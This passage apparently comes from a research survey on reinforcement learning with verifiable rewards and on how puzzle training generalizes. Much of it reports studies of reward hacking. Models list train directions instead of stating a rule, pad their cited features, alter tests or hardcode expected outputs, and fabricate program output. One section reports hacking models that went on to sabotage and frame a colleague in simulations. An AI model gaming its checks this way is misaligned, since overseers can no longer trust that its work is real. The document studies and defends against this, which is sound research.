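Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found this problem with SLR-Bench, a set of 1,000 puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and states which trains go east and which go west. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the directions. Here is a version with two trains:

- train0 has one car, car0, which is red. It goes east.
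- train1 has one car, car1, which is blue. It goes west.

In one task, a model must find a rule that predicts whether a train goes east or west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". But a model can answer "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which only repeats the prompt. A checker that applies the answer to each train and compares the results with the given directions will accept both. The checker can't require one particular rule, because a correct rule can take many forms.

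Helff and colleagues tell the two apart with a method they call isomorphic perturbation testing. A program renames every train and car but leaves colors and other attributes alone, so train0 might become t1 and car0 become c1. It then applies the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because train0 no longer exists. An answer that passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the final answer, so it also works on commercial models whose internal reasoning is secret.

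The table shows the number of shortcuts per 250 puzzles at each difficulty level. The last column gives the share of the hardest puzzles for which the model found a real rule.

| Model | Levels 1–5 | Levels 6–10 | Levels 11–15 | Levels 16–20 | Real rules, levels 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
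| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a real rule 3% of the time, but a checker that only compared directions would have scored it at about 77%. Some of the shortcuts looked like rules. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has any car on a list, and the list named the individual cars of the eastbound trains.

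Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use extra reasoning to find shortcuts. The results for GPT-5 mini support a milder conclusion, because going from low to high effort on the hardest puzzles added about 90 real rules as well as 59 shortcuts.

The researchers also found no shortcuts in eight models that they believe had no RLVR training, including GPT-4o and three Ministral models. This is weak evidence that RLVR causes shortcuts, because OpenAI has not published how it trained its models, and two OLMo models that had RLVR training took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR training than OLMo-3, took 13 shortcuts.

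Helff and colleagues got better evidence from a training experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned reward if its answer passed on the original puzzle, and the other only if its answer passed on the renamed puzzle. In the first run, the scores on original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original puzzles kept rising while the score on the renamed puzzles leveled off. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart, with a maximum reward of 10. In the second run, the two scores stayed together throughout. There was only one run of each kind, but the checker was the only difference between them.

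Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A model could instead describe every eastbound train by its cars: "a train goes east if it has a short red car and a long blue one, or three green ones, or ...". This is still a list, but it would pass on the renamed puzzle. Testing the answer on trains that were not in the prompt would be more likely to expose it.

### Why "python" is worse than "Certainly"

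Egashira and colleagues planted several errors in their arithmetic checker, including one that rewarded the word "python". They describe training as delayed if it reaches about the same accuracy later, plateaued if accuracy stops rising too early, and collapsed if accuracy falls. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
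| Rejects correct answers that use a common math format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Each of the two words earned full reward whatever the answer was. The model learned to start its response with "Certainly" and then solve the problem as usual. When it used "python", it instead wrote a short program and made up the output, because it had no way to run code. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, the right answer is 79.637, but the published "python" response gives −33.054.

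Rewarding a word also reinforces the style of answer that comes with it. Once nearly every response contains the word, the rewards no longer differ and learning stops. With "Certainly", learning stopped while the model could still do arithmetic. Qwen plateaued at 64.3%, a poor result because it was only 11 points above the 53.3% the model got without any training when it sampled its words less randomly.

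Egashira and colleagues use "conditional advantage" to measure the link between a phrase and correctness. They score a sample of responses with the exact checker, compute each response's group-relative advantage, and average the advantages of the responses that contain the phrase. Suppose two of four responses are correct, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If a phrase appears in both correct responses and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 3, or about +0.33. If it appears only in wrong responses, it is −1.

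They then trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

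"To the result" is a natural part of a worked sum, so the model used it more often and still got many answers right. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model eventually repeated the prompt over and over instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was less common. Correct answers without it also earned reward, and it never became common.

A reward error that is disastrous for one model can be harmless for another. Rewarding the word "python" had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, because the model never wrote it.

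Lowering a checker's error rate can also make results worse. Egashira and colleagues restricted the checker that accepted approximate answers to those on one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers, but the results got worse, especially for OLMo. A likely reason is that the model learned to aim too high or too low.

Wrongly rejecting answers did less damage, even in an extreme case where the checker rejected every response in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its responses. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

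These loopholes are artificial because few real checkers reward a single word. But the results for "python" and "Certainly" held up when Egashira and colleagues repeated the runs with three random seeds and when they trained a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Citing every possible reason

A checker can also test a real property of the answer but leave out something important. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with access policies, rules that allow or block requests. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. These can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to find exactly which features determine each decision.

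The model explains a decision by citing features. The exact reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a complete reason that the model cites:

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The full formula also penalizes a wrong decision and excessive length. Suppose three features determine the decision. A model that cites exactly those three scores 1, while one that also cites five irrelevant features has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, for a score of about 0.55.

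A common simpler reward depends only on whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. The explanation with eight features then also gets full reward, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each of several rewards, and computed the exact score in the background. The model's exact score before training was 0.731. Where the table has two scores, they come from two random seeds.

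| Reward used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall without precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Correct decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Exact score with 15% random errors per feature | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact score that can't tell some similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

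With the sufficiency reward, the model learned to pad its explanations by citing more features. The average number rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. On new policies, the sufficiency reward averaged 0.940 while the true score fell. The model also padded its explanations when the reward measured only recall. When the reward depended only on the decision, the model soon got every decision right, and 137 of the 150 steps had no effect because all the rewards in a group were equal.

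The selection error in the table comes from an audit done before training, without a model. A program writes explanations of known quality, including accurate, incomplete and padded ones. The selection error is the probability that the reward scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. The audit also records whether the reward scores explanations too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

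Arunkumar and colleagues summarize their runs with a formula:

damage ≈ slope × selection error × share of steps with unequal rewards

Damage is the loss in true score compared with exact training. The formula for expected damage multiplies the selection error by the share of steps with unequal rewards, then by a slope of 1.81 for optimistic rewards or 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With a selection error of 0.2 and unequal rewards in half of the steps, the expected damage is about 0.18 for an optimistic reward and 0.08 for a pessimistic one. The formula was fitted after the runs, so its close fit does not show that it can predict the results of new ones.

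They therefore repeated the work with different software, using two models and eight configurations. Padding appeared again in every run with the sufficiency reward, and optimistic rewards again did more damage for a given selection error. But the damage from the sufficiency reward fell from 0.218 points in the original runs to between 0.017 and 0.096 in the ten new ones, and the slopes fell to 0.565 and 0.175. Differences in the number of trainable parameters, numerical precision and amount of training did not explain the gap. The audit can therefore be used to identify rewards that encourage padding, but not to predict how much harm the padding will do.

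The padding could also go unnoticed. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested the models on real access policies, the padded explanations had the highest overall score, 0.779, because they included almost every relevant feature, which outweighed their low precision.

### Changing the test instead of solving the puzzle

In the experiments so far, the model could influence its reward only through its answer. Agents that write software can often edit the tests as well. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) reproduces this situation with the Countdown puzzle. The model receives one file with the numbers and the target and another with the test, and it can edit both. It earns reward if the test passes. A hidden exact check, not used in training, determines whether the answer solves the original puzzle. An attempt counts as hacking if it passes the test but fails the exact check.

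Khalifa and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models. Six improved at the puzzle without learning to hack, but Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did learn to hack. By the end of training, Qwen2.5-3B was hacking in 60.7% of its attempts, always by changing the problem to one it could solve.

Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had not hacked and gave them worked examples before reinforcement learning. The examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally altered the test when it could not find a solution. The researchers kept every example that passed the test, as many training pipelines do. That left 15,599 examples, of which about 1.2% (fewer than 200) were hacks.

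The models still almost never hacked after training on these examples, but reinforcement learning then raised the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B above 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's hacks altered the test, so the examples may have taught it that particular method.

The share of hacks in the examples also mattered. With 2,000 examples, Qwen2.5-3B ended up hacking about 19% of the time when 5% of the examples were hacks, and about half the time when 10% or 20% were. The 19% rate is well below the 60.7% the model reached without any examples, so the honest examples may have reduced hacking.

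Hacking also spread to other coding tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and showed them only some of the tests. The table gives the share of programs that passed the visible tests by hacking.

| Model | Before any training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |

Qwen3-8B's hacking rate rose from 3% after the worked examples to 17% after reinforcement learning. In these tasks, the models mostly wrote the expected results of the visible tests into their programs instead of altering the tests. This suggests they had learned a general tendency to target the tests rather than one trick. The rates are less certain than those for Countdown because they rely on classifications by a language model, GPT-5 nano, whose agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.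 The models hacked less often on harder problems from LeetCode.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Some loopholes don't make models worse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested the effect of ordinary gaps in unit tests and registered the main predictions in advance. The training problems were 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, which has about three tests per task. Zhang trained one group of models with these tests and another with the extended set from MBPP+, which has about 105 per task, using five random seeds for each group. The main model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder.

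After 400 steps, training rewards were 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. But on new problems, the models trained with the original tests scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. The difference was well within the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set beforehand, and models from two other families also stayed within that limit.

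The main model wrote 2,821 programs that earned reward but failed the extra tests. About 48% of them were wrong, and most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

Training did not seem to make these errors more common. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was about the same at the end as at the start, and doubling the training to 800 steps in the two other families did not increase it. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes. Zhang concludes that training with the weak tests mostly left existing errors in place rather than introducing new ones.

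The contrast with "python" probably arises because putting "python" in a response earned reward on every problem, so the model could use one habit everywhere. A gap in the tests for one Python task lets through only particular wrong programs, and a different task needs a different mistake. Correct programs also earn full reward, so when a group contains both correct programs and wrong ones that pass, the rewards don't favor the wrong ones. But in about one in eight groups with a passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so training sometimes pushed the model toward wrong code.

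Zhang's models were small, the runs were short, and the models could not edit the tests. A larger model or a longer run might find a trick that works on many tasks. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that an inflated reward always means a damaged model.

Mistaken rewards were also partly predictable before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Tasks with a higher share of such programs tended to produce more mistaken rewards in training (a rank correlation of 0.80).

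### Matching the remedy to the fault

Fuzzing a checker can reveal that it accepts wrong answers, but the right fix depends on why it accepts them. If answers can pass by relying on arbitrary names, as in the train puzzles, the checker should also test them on a copy of the problem with the names changed. If answers can include extra content without lowering the reward, as with the padded explanations, the reward should penalize irrelevant content.

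The simplest way to stop a model from altering the test is to keep the checker and the original problem where the model can't write to them. Khalifa and colleagues recommend this but tested only other remedies, on Qwen2.5-7B, starting from the contaminated examples. Reducing the reward for altered files kept hacking below 20%, and the model continued to improve at the puzzle. Telling the model not to alter the test also reduced hacking but badly hurt its performance. With the stricter wording, the share of puzzles it really solved fell to zero.

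Removing the hacks from the worked examples was most effective. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. This requires only one exact check per example.

A checker that rewards unverified claims needs a different fix. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) generated logic problems in which the model must decide whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. The model can support "yes" with a proof and "no" with a complete list of everything that does follow. They deliberately also rewarded "yes" without a valid proof, to imitate code checkers that accept a program because no test has found a bug.

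When the right answer is "no", the model can either claim "yes" and collect a certain reward b, or try to write the list and earn r if it is correct. If it succeeds with probability p, the list pays more on average when

p × r ÷ b > 1

Suppose a correct list earns 1 and the model succeeds 77% of the time, for an average reward of 0.77. If an unproved "yes" earns 0.7, the ratio of the first reward to the second is 1.1, and training should favor the honest answer. If it earns 0.9, the ratio is about 0.86, and training favors the false claim. When the ratio is just below 1, the model may improve at writing lists quickly enough to recover. In four runs with a ratio of 0.95, the share of honest answers on these problems fell at first, then recovered to between 68% and 85%.

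Raising the reward for the supported answer works only up to a point. In a similar experiment with code, the model had to either call a program correct or report a bug with an input that triggered it. At a reward ratio of 3, the two models tested recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs. For the logic problems, rewarding only answers with valid evidence worked much better, and the models then answered "no" on 90% to 99.5% of the problems where that was the honest answer.

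Sometimes an exact check exists but is too slow to run on every attempt. Egashira and colleagues tested using an exact check on some training steps and a faulty checker on the rest. When the faulty checker caused accuracy to plateau, using the exact check on one step in ten was enough to bring accuracy close to normal. When the faulty checker rewarded the word "python", one exact step in ten only slowed the collapse in accuracy, and preventing it took an exact check every second step. The model usually kept using the rewarded word but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

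Training a model not to exploit a checker's errors requires some independent information about correctness. Suppose a checker accepts two answers, A and B, and only one is right. The rewards are the same in either case, so the training record doesn't show which one is right. An update that makes B less likely could therefore suppress either the error or the correct answer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove more generally that even a complete record of the prompts, responses, rewards and model parameters is not enough to guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

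Their remedy, called projected audit correction, uses the true correctness of a sample of accepted answers. Let g be the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and h the direction that most quickly raises the probability of the errors found in the audit. Moving against h makes those errors less likely, but it may also make correct answers less likely. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of h that points along g and add this correction to the normal update:

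correction = −λ × (h − (g·h ÷ g·g) × g)

The constant λ sets the strength of the correction. For a small step, the correction itself leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer, and that 50% of all answers are correct and another 30% are wrong but accepted, so the acceptance rate is 80%. If the correction reduces the wrong but accepted answers to 25% while the acceptance rate stays at 80%, correct answers must rise to 55%.

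Moya and colleagues tested the method on a task in which a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters had to replace digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the last two digits right and the others wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. After ordinary GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the audit covered every accepted answer, and 95.2% when it covered a quarter of them.

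The small loss from partial auditing is encouraging, but the test was easy because every prompt allowed the same trick, so a few audited examples could represent the rest. Moya and colleagues had also trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers before reinforcement learning. Partial auditing would be less useful against rare or varied errors that the sample might miss. For most generated puzzles, a full check takes little enough compute to use as the reward itself.

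### From reward hacking to other misbehavior

Models that learn to hack may also misbehave in ways that have little to do with tests. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models documents about reward hacking, then trained them in some of the company's real coding environments. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models that learned to hack consistently misbehaved in other ways too, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Later results are mixed. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the effect with open models and found little misbehavior on all but one of their tests. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B, which they trained on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints on exploiting them. Models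 that learned to hack were more likely to misbehave in simulated scenarios, such as one that gave them a chance to frame a colleague. Fixing the loopholes prevented this, and so did telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this case, although the model still learned to hack. Giving it documents with a similar message before training did not help. These experiments all used coding tasks, and in at least two of them the models had learned about the hacks beforehand, so they do not show whether a less obvious shortcut, such as listing the directions of trains, would have the same effect.

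## Whether the skills carry over to other tasks

A solver can already do the puzzles, so training a language model on them is worthwhile mainly if the model also gets better at other things. Its improvement can extend to four levels, each further from the training problems:

- new instances, such as unfamiliar lists for a model that has learned to sort
- harder instances, such as lists longer than any in training
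- held-out environments, such as Sudoku for a model that has never practiced it
- ordinary benchmarks, such as competition math or programming problems that people wrote for other purposes

An unlimited supply of instances helps mainly with the first level. A model can't memorize the answers to problems it has never seen, but it can still learn a single template. If every prompt asks for numbers in ascending order, the model can learn to ignore the word "ascending" and still sort every new list correctly. It would then fail when asked for descending order.

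Gains tend to be smaller on tasks less similar to the training tasks, though not always. On the agent tasks of Shen and colleagues, where the best possible plan scores 1, the average score rose by 0.56 on new instances of the training types and by 0.63 on other optimization problems. It rose by only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of tasks that changed the structure of the decisions or limited how the agent could gather information.

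### Memorized answers and memorized rules

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Chulin Xie and colleagues tested whether models that had learned knights-and-knaves puzzles could still solve them after a small change. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, from two to eight characters. Their memorization score is the share of puzzles that a model solves in the original form but not after the change:

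memorization score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that it still solves after the change)

If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 after the change, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.36.

Some changes affected the logic, such as when a program replaced one character's statement and computed the new answer. Others affected only the wording, such as using unusual names or reordering the statements. Changing the logic generally hurt performance more than changing the wording. The memorization score reached about 50% for training puzzles with eight characters.

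The models did worst when the puzzle swapped the roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama3-8B's memorization score was about 80%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models already associated knights with honesty and did not apply the new rule.

The models also generalized, since training on puzzles of one size usually improved accuracy on other sizes, including larger ones. As training continued, the models memorized more puzzles, but when puzzles they had solved were changed, they failed a smaller share of them.

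This was supervised training on a fixed set of puzzles, with up to 50 passes through the data for Llama3-8B. Generating new puzzles would prevent that kind of memorization. There are about 10²⁴ puzzles with eight characters, and roughly 30% have a unique solution, so a generator would never need to repeat one. But new puzzles would not help with the swapped roles unless the generator also varied the usual rule.

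*Reasoning Core* cites earlier findings that training on BlocksWorld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, did not carry over even to minor variations of the puzzle. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, reports that reasoning skills transfer much less well when the prompt template differs between training and testing.

### More problems or more kinds of problem

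Zeng and colleagues tested whether more varied training helps by training on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments. Each collection contained all the smaller ones, and the training setup was otherwise identical. They used the same four models and 50 held-out environments as in their comparison of difficulty ranges. For all four models, accuracy on the held-out environments rose consistently as the collection grew.

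Even a single environment can supply unlimited problems, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. The choice of environments might explain some of it, because there was only one collection of each size and the first few environments may have been unusually poor practice for the others. All 306 environments also come from the same library, so some of what carried over may have been familiarity with its prompts and answer formats.

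In game research, Procgen's agents needed as many as 10,000 levels of a game before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. A level corresponds to one instance of a problem, and a puzzle generator can easily produce that many instances. Zeng and colleagues found a similar need for many kinds of problem. Their experiment stopped at 256 kinds, so it does not show where the gains would level off.

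In *Witness* (2026), a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved on puzzles with rules that were absent from training. The puzzles hide their rules, and the model has to discover them by interacting with the puzzle. During reinforcement learning, the model also improved on new combinations of rules. Its scores on the absent rules started near zero and ended about as high as its scores on the new combinations.

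Training on one kind of problem can also make a model worse at another. *Gym-V* (2026), which presents a library of visual environments, trained a model on one category at a time and tested it on held-out environments from all six categories. Training on cognition tasks transferred most broadly. Training on geometry transferred least and lowered some scores. In the worst cases, the model had learned a default strategy that worked in training but was wrong elsewhere. Transfer between multi-turn games was even less reliable. Training on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, made the model worse at the number puzzle 2048.

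### Reasoning Gym's transfer tests

Stojanovski and colleagues first tested transfer between similar tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several tasks from one category, then tested it on a held-out task from the same category. They ran each 50-problem test three times.

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0% | 16.7% |
| Algorithmic | 52.3% | 59.7% |
| Arithmetic | 89.7% | 96.0% |
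| Cognition | 40.3% | 42.3% |
| Games | 0.0% | 3.3% |

All five scores rose, but the tests are too small to confirm the smaller gains. With 50 problems, a score near 40% can have a standard error of about 7 points, so the cognition result could easily be due to chance. The games score of 3.3% amounts to only about five successes in 150 attempts, though Stojanovski and colleagues see it as a sign that training can create entirely new abilities.

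They then trained the same model on one category and tested it on others. The table shows the change in percentage points. An empty cell means the paper gives no result.

| Tested on | Score before | After algebra | After algorithmic | After logic | After games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | | +29.1 | | +21.8 |
| Algorithmic | 13.5% | +7.2 | | +2.9 | |
| ARC (grid patterns) | 6.5% | −2.3 | | | −2.2 |
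| Arithmetic | 29.6% | +16.6 | +15.6 | | |
| Cognition | 11.6% | | | +13.3 | +13.1 |
| Games | 8.4% | +0.8 | | −0.8 | |
| Geometry | 0.8% | | +22.3 | | +6.0 |
| Graphs | 19.8% | | | +9.1 | +2.7 |

Thirteen of the 16 results are gains, and some are large. The losses are small in absolute terms, but the ARC scores fell by about a third of their starting value. Another 13 combinations are missing, so the overall balance of gains and losses is uncertain.

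Better formatting may explain part of the improvement. Training gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.2 for the right format, and Stojanovski and colleagues attribute some of the early jump in reward to this bonus. The scores in the table count only correct answers, but an answer gets no credit if the checker can't parse it. A model that starts at 0.8% in geometry could therefore improve a lot just by formatting its answers properly. Training another copy on the format bonus alone would have shown how much of the improvement came from formatting.

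### Why gains in Qwen models need care

For the third test, Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, then tested them on two standard benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems). This measures transfer from generated math to human-written math, which are more alike than puzzles and math.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH before | MATH after |
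|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 77.1% | 77.6% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.2% | 76.7% | 48.5% | 58.2% |

Each GSM8K score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so gains of 0.5 points are indistinguishable from chance. The standard error on MATH is about 0.7 points, so Llama's gain of 1.1 points is also weak evidence. Qwen's gain of 9.7 points is far too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear.

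Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that random rewards can improve Qwen models at math but do little for Llama models. A Qwen model's gain on MATH may therefore come from using a style of reasoning it already had, rather than from the generated problems. Training another copy of the model with random rewards would test this. Another test is to train a model from a different family, and Llama gained almost nothing in that test.

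The prompts may also have affected the result. The GSM8K prompt included eight worked examples, while the MATH prompt, the only one with a large gain, had none. Training may have partly replaced the help that examples give, as with ReSyn.

### RLVE on ordinary benchmarks

Zeng and colleagues tested their environments on ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model that had almost stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of training on about 136,000 problems in math, code, logic, science and instruction following. They trained it on all 400 environments and measured its average score on six benchmarks, four of competition math, one of programming and one of logic. The score rose by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours. Continuing the original training raised it by only 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU hours.

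The environments clearly helped when the old data no longer did, but another new set of problems might have helped too. A second experiment is more informative because neither set of training problems was left over from earlier training. Zeng and colleagues started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had not yet been through reinforcement learning for reasoning. They trained one copy on the environments and another on DeepMath-103K for the same number of steps. The copy trained on the environments scored about 2 points higher on average. It did better on programming, logic and most math tests, and about the same on AIME.

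This is good evidence of transfer, since DeepMath contains only math problems and four of the six benchmarks test math. The random-reward problem is also less serious here because both copies started from the same model and were rewarded for correct answers. However, Zeng and colleagues tested only models with 1.5 billion parameters in these two experiments. RACES and TRON produced similar gains, about 2 to 3 points, in models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

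A higher average score can hide losses on particular tasks. When Xiang and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 300 environments, its average rose by 0.6 points, but its instruction-following score fell from 70.6 to 69.3 and its coding score from 47.2 to 46.9. These drops may be due to chance, but others are much larger. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* describes one set of experiments in which training on math alone improved performance on logic puzzles by 13.35% but reduced coding performance by 3.23%. Training on math and puzzles together reduced coding performance by 22.56%.

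Such losses don't always occur. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on math barely changed scores on six general benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. Training on a broad mix of tasks may also help prevent losses, as it did for Nemotron 3 Super.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

A higher score can mean that a model solves new problems, or that it more reliably solves those it could already solve occasionally. Researchers call the second effect sharpening. To tell the two apart, they measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

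pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The averages in this invented example are for a test with just two problems.

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51.3% |

Training almost triples the score for a single attempt. But with 256 attempts, the untrained model will nearly always solve both problems, while the trained model will usually solve only one.

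Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models beat their base models in math, code and questions about images when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose. On the math benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. They concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did not give the models fundamentally new reasoning abilities, whereas learning from a stronger model's solutions did.

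Guessing can inflate pass@k. On a yes-or-no question, flipping a coin gives a pass@10 of 99.9%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on 25 hard GSM8K questions it had answered correctly, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of them. Guessing is much less of a problem in Sudoku, because a random grid is almost never correct.

*ProRL*, also from 2025, came to the opposite conclusion. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), *ProRL* argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even in many attempts.

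### How length limits distort the comparison

Part of the disagreement comes from limits on response length. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model on 1,000 problems. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the base model reached the limit in 30.6% of its attempts and the trained model in 12.2%. The base model did not overtake the trained model under this limit. At 16,000 tokens it appeared to, but the difference could have been chance. At 32,000 tokens it clearly did.

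Chen Yang also retested nine public models at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. Only one narrowly met a statistical standard for being ahead of its base model with few attempts and behind with many, and none did after correcting for the number of models tested. With 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems, two trained 1.5-billion-parameter models, one of them ProRL, fell behind their base model between 11 and about 60 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss in up to 128 attempts.

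Training affected similar problems very differently. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. On average, hard problems became easier. The trained models did worse on the 2% to 3% of previously solvable problems where they kept giving the same wrong answer.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they started from and divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving new problems. A problem counted as new if the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change for models with up to 7 billion parameters. When the starting model had enough tokens to finish, most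 of the gain came from being right more often. New problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and math problems.

Shan Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. After further attempts and a reading of the solutions, only about five (3.5%) still counted as newly solved. At the token limit used in training, the whole physics gain of a later version of ProRL came from finishing within that limit. These results favor sharpening, but almost all of the models had been trained mainly on math, and 18 of the 20 had no more than 7 billion parameters.

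### Evidence from generated problems

Generated problems allow a stricter test, because researchers can control what a model knows at the start and check every step it takes. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters. For example, if the rules allow replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", the model can shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter and earned a reward only if that letter was correct.

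Each response could have at most 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step, and reused them on later problems. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts worked less well and produced many more invalid shortcuts.

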